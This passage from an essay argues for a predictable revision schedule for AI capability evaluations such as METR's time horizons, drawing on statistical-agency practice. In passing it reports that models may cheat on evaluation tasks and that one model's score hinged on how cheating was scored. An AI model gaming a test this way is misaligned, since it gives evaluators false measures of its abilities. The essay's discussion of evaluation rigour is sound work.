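**New elicitation methods.** A new elicitation method should trigger an update only if it changes results by more than the ordinary variation between setups. When METR moved the same tasks to new testing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, but the difference in its task scores was not statistically significant. A gain as large as the one GPT-4 Turbo got from a new scaffold is clearly a reason to update.

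When a new model does surprisingly well, waiting until its result is statistically incompatible with the trend can take too long. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Doubling every four months from 5 hours 20 minutes would have predicted a time horizon of about 8.2 hours. That is well inside METR's interval for Opus 4.6, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a strict test would not have flagged the result. Cotra revised the forecast anyway. This was sensible, since a false alarm leads to one extra analysis and missing an acceleration could be much worse.

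**Errors in tests** need the quickest response because other people copy the numbers. An evaluator who can't yet correct a score can still publish the range of possible values, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score depended on how METR treated cheating. Journalists will sometimes report an uncertainty when it is the main finding, as eWeek did in its headline *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

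### The cost of frequent reports

A full time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. METR says these should take about a day in theory, but that the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to check the runs in which a model may have cheated. METR's capacity is limited, and in the spring it had no published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Retesting old models takes staff time away from testing new ones.

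Very frequent reports would also be noisy, because monthly changes in a single score would be small compared with its uncertainty. Horizons grow by only about a fifth in a month. Even after the January improvements, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, and horizons take more than four months to grow that much. Comparisons between models are more precise because, as METR notes, its errors for different models are highly correlated. Evaluators could run a small set of tasks on every new model to check whether it is far ahead of the last one, without producing a full report.

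This favours BEA's approach of publishing a quick estimate, labelling it as such, and revising it on a known schedule. For AI, that could mean a short check of each major model within days and a full report every three or four months, with early updates for the three kinds of news above. Anthropic had trouble with its old three-month testing interval, which is a reason not to go much faster.

The schedule and triggers for revising claims should be public before the results come in. The International Monetary Fund recommends that statistical agencies make revisions predictable, give advance notice of their causes and effects, and provide long series of revised data. AI developers have an additional reason to follow this advice, because a company that decides case by case when to update could publish reassuring news at once and leave worrying news for the next scheduled report.
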